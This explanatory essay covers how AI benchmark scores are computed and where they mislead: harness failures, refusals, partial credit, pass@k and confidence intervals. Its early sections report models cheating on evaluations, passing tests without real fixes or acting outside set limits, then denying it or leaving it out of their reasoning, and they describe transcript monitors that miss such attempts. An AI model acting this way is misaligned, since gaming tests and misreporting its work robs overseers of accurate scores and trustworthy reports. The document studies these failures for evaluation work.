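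CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a more automated system. Several language models each receive the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model flags possible cheating, rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Supplying the intended solution helped considerably, because a model without it may mistake an unusual but legitimate approach for a shortcut.

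CAISI found few cases of successful cheating in its older logs. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 by satisfying the tests without a real fix, and o3 passed 2 by consulting newer versions of the code. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Cursor's 63% for a newer model suggests that low rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current models, though the two evaluators used different benchmarks and prompts.

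*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures how often newer models try to cheat. In its tests, a model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system by hacking within set limits. AISI counts any action outside those limits as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

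These rates don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores, because an attempt may fail. They are also minimum figures, since AISI's language model monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat.

The models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of its cases. An evaluator therefore has to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote about it.

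Cheating that reviewers miss raises the score. If f is the share of runs that succeed fairly, c the share that pass by cheating, and d the share of those cheating passes that reviewers detect, then counting detected cheating as failure gives

score = f + c(1 − d)

In the 100-run example, a reviewer who catches 6 of the 8 cheating passes and counts them as failures reports 54%, when catching all 8 would give 52%. If the reviewer discards the caught runs instead, the result is 54/94, or 57.4%, when catching all 8 would give 52/92, or 56.5%.

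False alarms lower the score, but people usually check flagged runs and can correct them. People don't normally check unflagged runs, so the remaining error tends to inflate the score. AISI estimated how much cheating its monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found, which cannot account for methods nobody has noticed. Reading a random sample of unflagged passes would help. If readers found no cheating in 100 of them, the true rate among unflagged passes would probably be below 3%, provided the readers could recognise cheating.

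### Refusals and safety filters

A model that refuses a task usually scores 0 on it, even if it has the necessary skill. The refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter. Most evaluators used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through the API, where the model gave no answer if its filter flagged a request. An evaluator could score this as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a choice between a "pure" evaluation, meant to exclude the older model's influence, and a "practical" one that includes refusals and substitute answers.

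Artificial Analysis (2026) let the older model step in, which happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. To see what this does to a score, suppose that Fable 5 solves 70% of the tasks it answers and Opus 4.8 solves half of the remaining 8%:

refusals counted as failures: 0.92 × 70% = 64.4%

older model answers instead: 0.92 × 70% + 0.08 × 50% = 68.4%

refusals discarded: 70%

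The 68.4% figure describes what a customer using both models would get, so it partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. The 70% figure covers only Fable 5, but it leaves out many of the science questions.

The harness can also affect how often a model refuses. When LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another. If refusals count as failures, the highest possible score is about 51% in the first harness and 83% in the second. With Claude Opus 5, the second harness produced more refusals than the first on most of the benchmarks tested, so an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction for each harness.

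Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for a buyer, because a refused task doesn't get done. It is much riskier in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a low score may show only that the safety filter worked, and someone who got around the filter could use whatever the model can do. Evaluators therefore sometimes test a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, presumably for this reason.

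Benchmark builders can also remove tasks that models often refuse. Terminal-Bench dropped two such tasks from version 4.0. This makes scores easier to compare, but the benchmark no longer tests whatever those tasks required.

### Crashes and time limits

Discarding a run because it crashed can be a mistake, even if the crash had nothing to do with the model. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change detectably, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

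Discarding those crashes would have raised the score by removing likely failures. In the 100-run example, if all 10 crashed runs would have failed, the fair score with cheating discarded is 57%, not 63%.

Beyond three times the recommended resources, scores rose faster than errors fell. With no limit, scores were 6 points higher than under the strictest setting. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impractical, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing such packages and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write a small program from scratch.

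Whether this kind of crash counts as a model failure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If working within limited memory is part of the task, the run is a failure. If the limit comes only from the evaluator's servers, the evaluator should raise it and repeat the runs for every model, since repeating them under the same limit would probably produce the same crashes.

Time limits raise the same question. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely exceed, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. Its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Being slow and wordy is a real weakness, but a setting that allows longer outputs, which Terminal-Bench had not switched on, might have prevented some of the errors.

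### Separating model failures from harness failures

The harness can also cause failures that don't look like crashes. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four harnesses. For each run, they recorded how well the agent did the task and whether the run ended normally with something the grader could assess. They call the share of runs that ended this way the *valid completion rate*.

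The two measures can diverge sharply. These are the results for one model, Kimi K2.7, on ClawMark, a simulation of office work that lasts several days:

| Harness | Valid completion rate | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 59 |

Kimi's 70 points with OpenCode show that it was not bad at office work, but an evaluator who saw only the Codex CLI results would find no technical errors and might conclude that it was. Zhang and colleagues found one possible fault in Pi CLI. In about 40% of runs, the model's reasoning mentioned an action that the model then never issued. But those runs scored almost as well as the others, so this does not explain the low average.

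DeepAgents, by contrast, earned almost a third of its points in runs that did not end properly. Zhang and colleagues stopped any turn that lasted more than 30 minutes, graded the work done so far and moved on to the next simulated day, so a run could time out and still earn points. Discarding all such runs, or scoring them zero, would leave real progress uncounted.

Even small differences in the rule for which successes count can change a ranking. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model MiniMax M3 scored 31.1% with DeepAgents and 30.6% with Codex CLI. When Zhang and colleagues counted only successes from runs that ended properly, the score with DeepAgents fell to 25.6% and the score with Codex CLI stayed at 30.6%.

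An evaluator can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. If every model does badly in one harness, the harness is probably the cause, and if one model does badly in every harness, the cause is probably the model. Often neither pattern appears. On the same 45 tasks, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored higher than MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI (36.1% vs. 30.6%) but lower with OpenCode (32.2% vs. 62.8%).

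## Pass or fail, partial credit and repeated attempts

In one test, an agent spent 493 steps filing an expense claim for a conference trip. It read the reimbursement policy, matched receipts with bank charges, filled in five expense lines and submitted the report. But it made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and didn't attach a few images. The run scored 76% with partial credit and 0 on a scale that counts only fully completed tasks.

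Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this run in *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They report both scales, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

### Full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Each task has a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average, which the grader compares with the final state of the computer. The agent can satisfy them in any order. If checkpoint i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, then for one task

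partial score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

full completion = 1 if every checkpoint passes, and 0 otherwise

The weights vary by task, and the benchmark's builders had annotators check that they were balanced. Scores depend on the choice of weights, just as rubric scores depend on how points are assigned.

The best full-completion score in the June 2026 paper was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. These are the results for the three models that could take several actions per step:

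| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a finished task always has a partial score of 100%:

(partial score − full completion) / (1 − full completion)

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned nearly the same partial credit, but Opus 4.7 finished about 5 percentage points more of the tasks. GPT-5.5 made up the difference by getting further on the tasks it didn't finish.

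OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The nearest comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Comparing the 72.6% with the 20.6% would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled the share of tasks they could do.

Even those two are not properly comparable. OpenAI used only the tasks in the benchmark's August release that work without internet access. Yuan and colleagues used the June release, and they warn against comparing results across releases because repairs to tasks and websites can change the scores.

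OpenAI's table doesn't include a full-completion score for Astra, and other systems' results don't reliably predict it. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a leaderboard from the benchmark's data partner, lists one run of Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 73.1% and full completion of 33.3%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists an agent from the company Simular at 73.0% and 28.3%, both self-reported. Astra might also fully complete about 30% of the tasks, but we can't infer that from a partial score of 73%.

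The best Opus 5 run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard reached 77.7% partial credit and 44.3% full completion. OpenAI's table compares Astra and Opus 5 on the same offline tasks, where Astra scored 72.6% and Opus 5 scored 70.2%, so the 77.7% from Snorkel's leaderboard should not be used to rank Opus 5 above Astra. Partial credit and full completion can also rank two settings of the same model differently. When Opus 5 went from "high" to "xhigh" effort, its partial credit rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, while its full completion fell from 36.9% to 33.3%.

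Epoch AI charts full completion for this benchmark, while OpenAI's table uses partial credit, so readers have to check the label before comparing scores.

Partial credit is more useful than full completion to a developer trying to improve a weak model. GPT-5.5 left 94 of the 108 tasks unfinished. It earned some credit on 74 of them and none on the other 20, but all 94 score zero under full completion. None of the four models that Yuan and colleagues compared finished any of the 17 longest tasks, so full completion can't rank the models on those tasks.

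A buyer probably cares more about finished work. Finding the mistakes in an expense claim that is 76% right may take longer than filing a new one. Partial credit also depends on what the checkpoints reward. If one checkpoint requires the existing rows of a spreadsheet to stay unchanged, an agent that never opens the file will pass it, much like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. Yuan and colleagues checked that their checkpoints corresponded to meaningful progress, partly for this reason.

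### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

Models don't behave identically on every run, so evaluators often run each task several times. Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs. Researchers use *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* for the chance that all k succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 10 runs, 5 successes and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Ten of these contain only failures and ten contain only successes, so

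pass@3 = 1 − 10/120 ≈ 92%

pass^3 = 10/120 ≈ 8%

Cubing the 50% success rate instead of using combinations makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low on average, because it allows the same run to be drawn more than once. Here it gives 12.5% for three successes in a row.

The evaluator should calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them, because the overall success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Consider two agents that each succeed in half of all runs. The first always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%. The second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

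Real results show the same thing. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, independently each time, four attempts would have solved

1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 96%

So Sol must have had almost no chance of solving many of the tasks it missed. Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it could do.

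pass@k suits work in which one success is enough and failures cost little. A mathematician can throw away nine bad proofs if a proof checker accepts the tenth. It is also the natural choice for some tests of dangerous capabilities, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to break in only once. pass^k suits work where every case counts, such as handling refunds without supervision. A customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from the agent having handled the previous two correctly.

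Pass@k describes what a user would get only if the user can recognise a successful attempt. The benchmark's grader does this with an answer key or hidden tests, which the user usually doesn't have. A user who picks one of the k attempts at random has the same success rate as with a single attempt.

An unreliable checker loses much of the gain. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and makes ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is 65%. Now suppose that the user takes the first answer accepted by a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are so common that only a third of the accepted answers are right:

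(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 1/3

The checker accepts at least one of the ten answers about 96% of the time, so the user gets a correct answer about 32% of the time, which is half the pass@10 score.

Choosing the best of several complete evaluations usually raises a score less than choosing the best attempt at each task, because the same setting must be used for every task. OpenAI's launch table, for example, reports each model's highest score at any effort level.

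### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose it knows the answers to some questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly. A lucky guess raises the score in the same way as a wrong answer that a judge accepts, so the Rogan–Gladen correction applies. With no correct answers rejected, it simplifies to

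corrected score = (score − g) / (1 − g)

With four options, g is 25%. A raw score of 25% becomes 0, 40% becomes 20%, and 100% stays at 100%.

The correction doesn't change which of two models scores higher on a test where every question has the same number of options. It matters more when evaluators combine or compare tests. A score of 60% on yes-or-no questions becomes 20%, while 60% on four-option questions becomes 47%.

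The formula crudely assumes that each answer reflects either full knowledge or a blind guess. In practice a model may rule out two options and guess between the others, and the correction counts some of that partial knowledge as full knowledge. A corrected score can also be negative. Qwen3-14B's score of 21.1% on MMLU, under likelihood scoring with a chat template, becomes about −5%.

Agent benchmarks have no answer options from which to calculate g, but g can be the score of an agent that does nothing or acts at random. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and the GPT-4o agent scored 35%, which gives the GPT-4o agent a corrected score of about −5%.

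### Why all-or-nothing scores can jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent must get all of them right, and each step has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% barely changes the right-hand column. The smaller increase from 90% to 99% takes the agent from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. If a benchmark gave credit for each step, its average score would equal the left-hand column, with no jump.

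This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did far better. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. If they were right, a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

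Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in performance between smaller and larger models came from the scoring. For instance, an arithmetic answer earned credit only if every digit was right. When they rescored the same outputs by how much of each answer would have to change to be correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

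Wei replied that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is hardly better than an answer that is further off.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because progress on individual steps can be gradual while the number of finished tasks rises sharply. The sharp rise is what matters to someone whose job is to finish such tasks. For forecasters, the practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that a partial-credit score may give earlier warning than a score that stays near zero.

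A forecaster can't estimate the full-completion rate by simply raising the partial score to the power of the number of checkpoints, because checkpoints on the same task tend to pass or fail together and some tasks are much easier than others. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have finished about one task in eleven million, but it finished about one in five.

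### Scoring against human performance on ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks also give credit for how efficiently a model succeeds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed on their first try (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without adding to its count.

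About ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline, h. If the model completes the level in a actions,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A level that the model doesn't complete scores 0. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for such games, gives the formula above as the one in the official scoring software. The equation in the Foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

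Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, the Foundation stops a model at five times the baseline to save money, so a completed level never scores below 4%. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, although stopping also prevents the model from attempting later levels.

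The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because the first levels are easy and a player can sometimes pass them by luck. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and a model completes the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions but never finishes the fifth. Its score is

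(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 27%

The same play would give quite different results on other scales:

| Scale | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole game completed | 0% |
| Share of levels completed | 80% |
| Weighted efficiency without squaring | 37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 rule | 27% |

The total score is the average over all the games.

In April 2026, three weeks after launch, the Foundation changed the rule. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline on each level changed from the second-best human to the median, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very fast baseline partly rewarded luck. And under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could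 not reach 100%, even after easily beating it on all the others.

The new baseline alone can raise a score substantially. If the second-best human needed 20 actions, the median human needed 30 and a model took 60, changing the baseline from the second-best human to the median raises the level score from 11% to 25%. The higher cap lets good levels make up for a weak one. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four levels can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100% overall.

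The change was tiny in absolute terms for the models of the time. In its launch post in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. The revised paper lists four models, with scores from 0.10% for Grok 4.20 to 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize describes the net effect as an increase of 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI, but three of the four models scored less than 0.5% even after the change, so they can't have gained that much.

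The often-repeated statement that humans score 100% means that each game was completed by at least two people, not that a typical person completes them all. For the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, ARC Prize reports 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The 100% figure is closer to pass@k than to an average person's score because it depends on whether anyone in a small group could finish each game.

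momom2, a forum commenter, objects that the rule punishes any performance below the human level so heavily that it is close to a pass-or-fail test of matching the best human. That was a fairer description of the original baseline than of the median, and scores in the middle of the range do occur. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. But momom2 is right that the scale can't measure performance far above the human baseline. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and a future model that needed half as many actions as Astra would gain at most 0.1 points on its higher score.

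## Averaging results and stating uncertainty

Like the SWE-bench score, most headline scores are averages that count every item equally, and most readers assume the items represent a wider set of tasks. Changing the weights can change which model ranks first, and a small or narrow set of items can make the gap between two models meaningless.

### Averaging over items or over categories

Suppose a benchmark has 900 coding questions and 100 law questions:

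| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (900 questions) | 80% | 75% |
| Law (100 questions) | 40% | 70% |
| Average over items | 76% | 74.5% |
| Average over categories | 60% | 72.5% |

If category c contains n_c of the N items and has an average score of s_c, and there are C categories, then

average over items = Σ (n_c / N) × s_c

average over categories = (1 / C) × Σ s_c

Model A leads on the average over items because 90% of the items are about coding, while Model B leads on the average over categories because law then counts for half. A buyer could instead weight the categories by their share of the work they need done. Model A is the better choice if law makes up less than a seventh of that work, and Model B if it makes up more.

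*Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) found such a reversal when comparing models that judge relevance in online shopping. It recommends weighting tasks equally when they are equally important, and by sample size when the mix of real traffic matters. Weighting by sample size works only if the test has the same mix as the traffic, and many benchmarks probably have more items in some categories just because those items were easier to collect.

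The choice of average often hardly matters. *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 genomic models on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and the two averages gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988). Two models can swap places only if they have different strengths, like the coder and the lawyer in the table.

Averaging over categories also gives small categories a lot of influence. In the example, one law question moves the category average by 0.5 points, while one coding question moves it by less than 0.06. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) accepts this drawback to stop its largest benchmark from dominating the result. The average also depends on how the builders divide the questions into categories. If they split coding into Python and Java, coding would go from half of the score to two-thirds.

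### The standard error of a score

A different set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of that difference. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 80% on 198 questions, the size of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, this is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

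A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 5.6 points here, from 74.4% to 85.6%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error under every score. The method treats the questions as random draws from a larger imaginary pool, so the confidence interval describes the model's accuracy on that pool. NIST's *New Report* on AI 800-3 contrasts this "generalized accuracy" with "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in the test. Benchmark accuracy has a narrower interval because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant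 on the benchmark but not on the wider pool.

Estimating a score's uncertainty takes almost no work, because the basic formula needs only the score and the number of questions. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Small benchmarks

The interval above assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). By the central limit theorem (CLT), this is roughly true for large tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

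With fewer questions, the results can be absurd. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that it would answer the next thousand correctly too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
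|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 correct | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 correct | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80% of 198 correct | 74.4% to 85.6% | 73.9% to 85.0% |

At 198 questions the two nearly agree, so Miller's simpler formula does little harm there. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how many questions are enough to make that formula safe. They argue that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests, so evaluators may as well use them everywhere.

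Once models solve some of the tasks on a hard benchmark and fail others, comparing their success rates takes as much data as it would on an easy benchmark. Wang (2025) accepts in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a single solution to an important open problem is convincing, because a model can't solve such a problem by luck.

### Related questions

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong. Suppose the 198 questions come in groups of three, and a model gets either all three right or all three wrong in each group. The test then has only 66 independent results, so the standard error for a score of 80% is 4.9 points instead of 2.8.

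Real groups usually fall somewhere between that and full independence. Miller handles them with a *clustered* standard error:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)]

Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other is below. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains.

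The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found it raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 2,500 questions made by translating 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

SWE-bench issues may also form groups, since an agent that handles one project's code well will probably do well on that project's other issues. But with only 12 projects, the clustered formula would have little data. Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups stayed accurate.

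### Comparing two models on the same questions

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. This wastes information when both models answered the same questions, because hard questions tend to lower both scores and easy ones to raise both. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions:

| | Model B correct | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A correct | 146 | 14 |
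| Model A wrong | 4 | 36 |

Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 75%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 4.2 points

The 95% interval for the 5-point gap then runs from about −3 to 13, so it is unclear which model is better. A *paired comparison* uses the difference on each question, dᵢ, which is 1 if only Model A is right, −1 if only Model B is right and 0 otherwise. With an average difference of d̄,

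paired standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))] ≈ 2.1 points

The interval is now about 1 to 9, which favours Model A. The 182 questions on which the models had the same result no longer add noise from differences in question difficulty.

This calculation requires each model's result on every question, but many developers publish only totals. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that the paired standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score when each model answers each question once. For scores near 80% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, that standard error is 1.8 points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. For the two models in the table above, the rule would give 2.8 points instead of 2.1, because they agree unusually often.

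The uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores depends on how much the models agree, which differs for each pair, so an error bar beside each model on a leaderboard can't fully show it.

### Repeated runs

A score can also vary from run to run. The pass^k example compared an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks with one that has a 50% chance on each. On 500 tasks, both have a standard error of 2.2 points after one run. The first agent gets the same score on every run, so its standard error stays at 2.2 points however many runs are averaged. Averaging ten runs reduces the second agent's standard error to 0.7 points.

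Most agents lie between these extremes. If each task gets K attempts,

variance of the average score = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

V_tasks measures how much the agent's success rate varies from task to task, and V_runs is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the V_runs term. A common mistake is to treat ten answers to each of 198 questions as answers to 1,980 independent questions. At a score of 80%, this gives a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too small because the test still has only 198 questions.

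In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They tested three open models in two harnesses, at two settings each, and ran the full benchmark ten times for every combination. The gap between the best and worst scores for a combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, but a developer who ran it only once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

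The standard deviation of those ten Qwen scores was 1.4 points. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for one run, which includes both sources of variation, so we can estimate the part that comes from the choice of tasks:

√(1.9² − 1.4²) ≈ 1.3 points

Ten runs would reduce the total from 1.9 to about 1.4 points, and even a thousand runs would reduce it only to 1.3. These figures are rough because ten scores give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation.

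Developers sometimes try to remove the randomness by setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. This didn't work in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, because small numerical differences in the software that runs the model were enough to change what an agent did. In two runs on the same Django issue, Qwen wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, which was the only one to fix the bug.

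Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose even where it works. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the run cannot reduce it.

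Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers are for comparing agents on the same 500 tasks. To find out whether the new agent is better at similar tasks, an evaluator needs a paired comparison that also accounts for the choice of tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs. Those intervals would suit a claim about Terminal-Bench's own tasks, but most readers care about technical work in general.

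Combining repetition with pairing lets an evaluator detect smaller differences between models. Wang estimates that without either method, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a 164-question coding test, to be distinguishable. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, where collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test would usually detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The paper seems to make an arithmetic mistake, using 1/9 for a variance that its own assumptions put at 1/12. With 1/12, the figures are about 12.9 and 6.8, a similar reduction.

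An average score can also stay stable across runs while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. A user who depends on one of those scenarios would find the agent much less predictable than the average suggests.

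### Errors that confidence intervals leave out

All of these intervals describe only random variation. They are calculated as if the verdicts were correct and the items were a fair sample, so they don't account for a grader with a consistent bias. The example judge that turned a true accuracy of 40% into a raw score of 54% would produce about the same score on a test of any size. The 95% interval would be roughly 51% to 57% with 1,000 answers and 53.7% to 54.3% with 100,000. A larger test narrows the interval around 54%, but the evaluator still has to correct for the judge's errors to estimate the true accuracy.

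Flawed items have the same effect, and repeated runs can make them look like a weakness of the model. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On most tasks, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and failed each time, and its wrong patches for a task tended to resemble each other.

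Mehta concludes that the models repeatedly misread the same issues. That may well be the main cause, but tests that reject correct patches would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of this benchmark's items. Someone has to read the patches and the tests to find out which it is.

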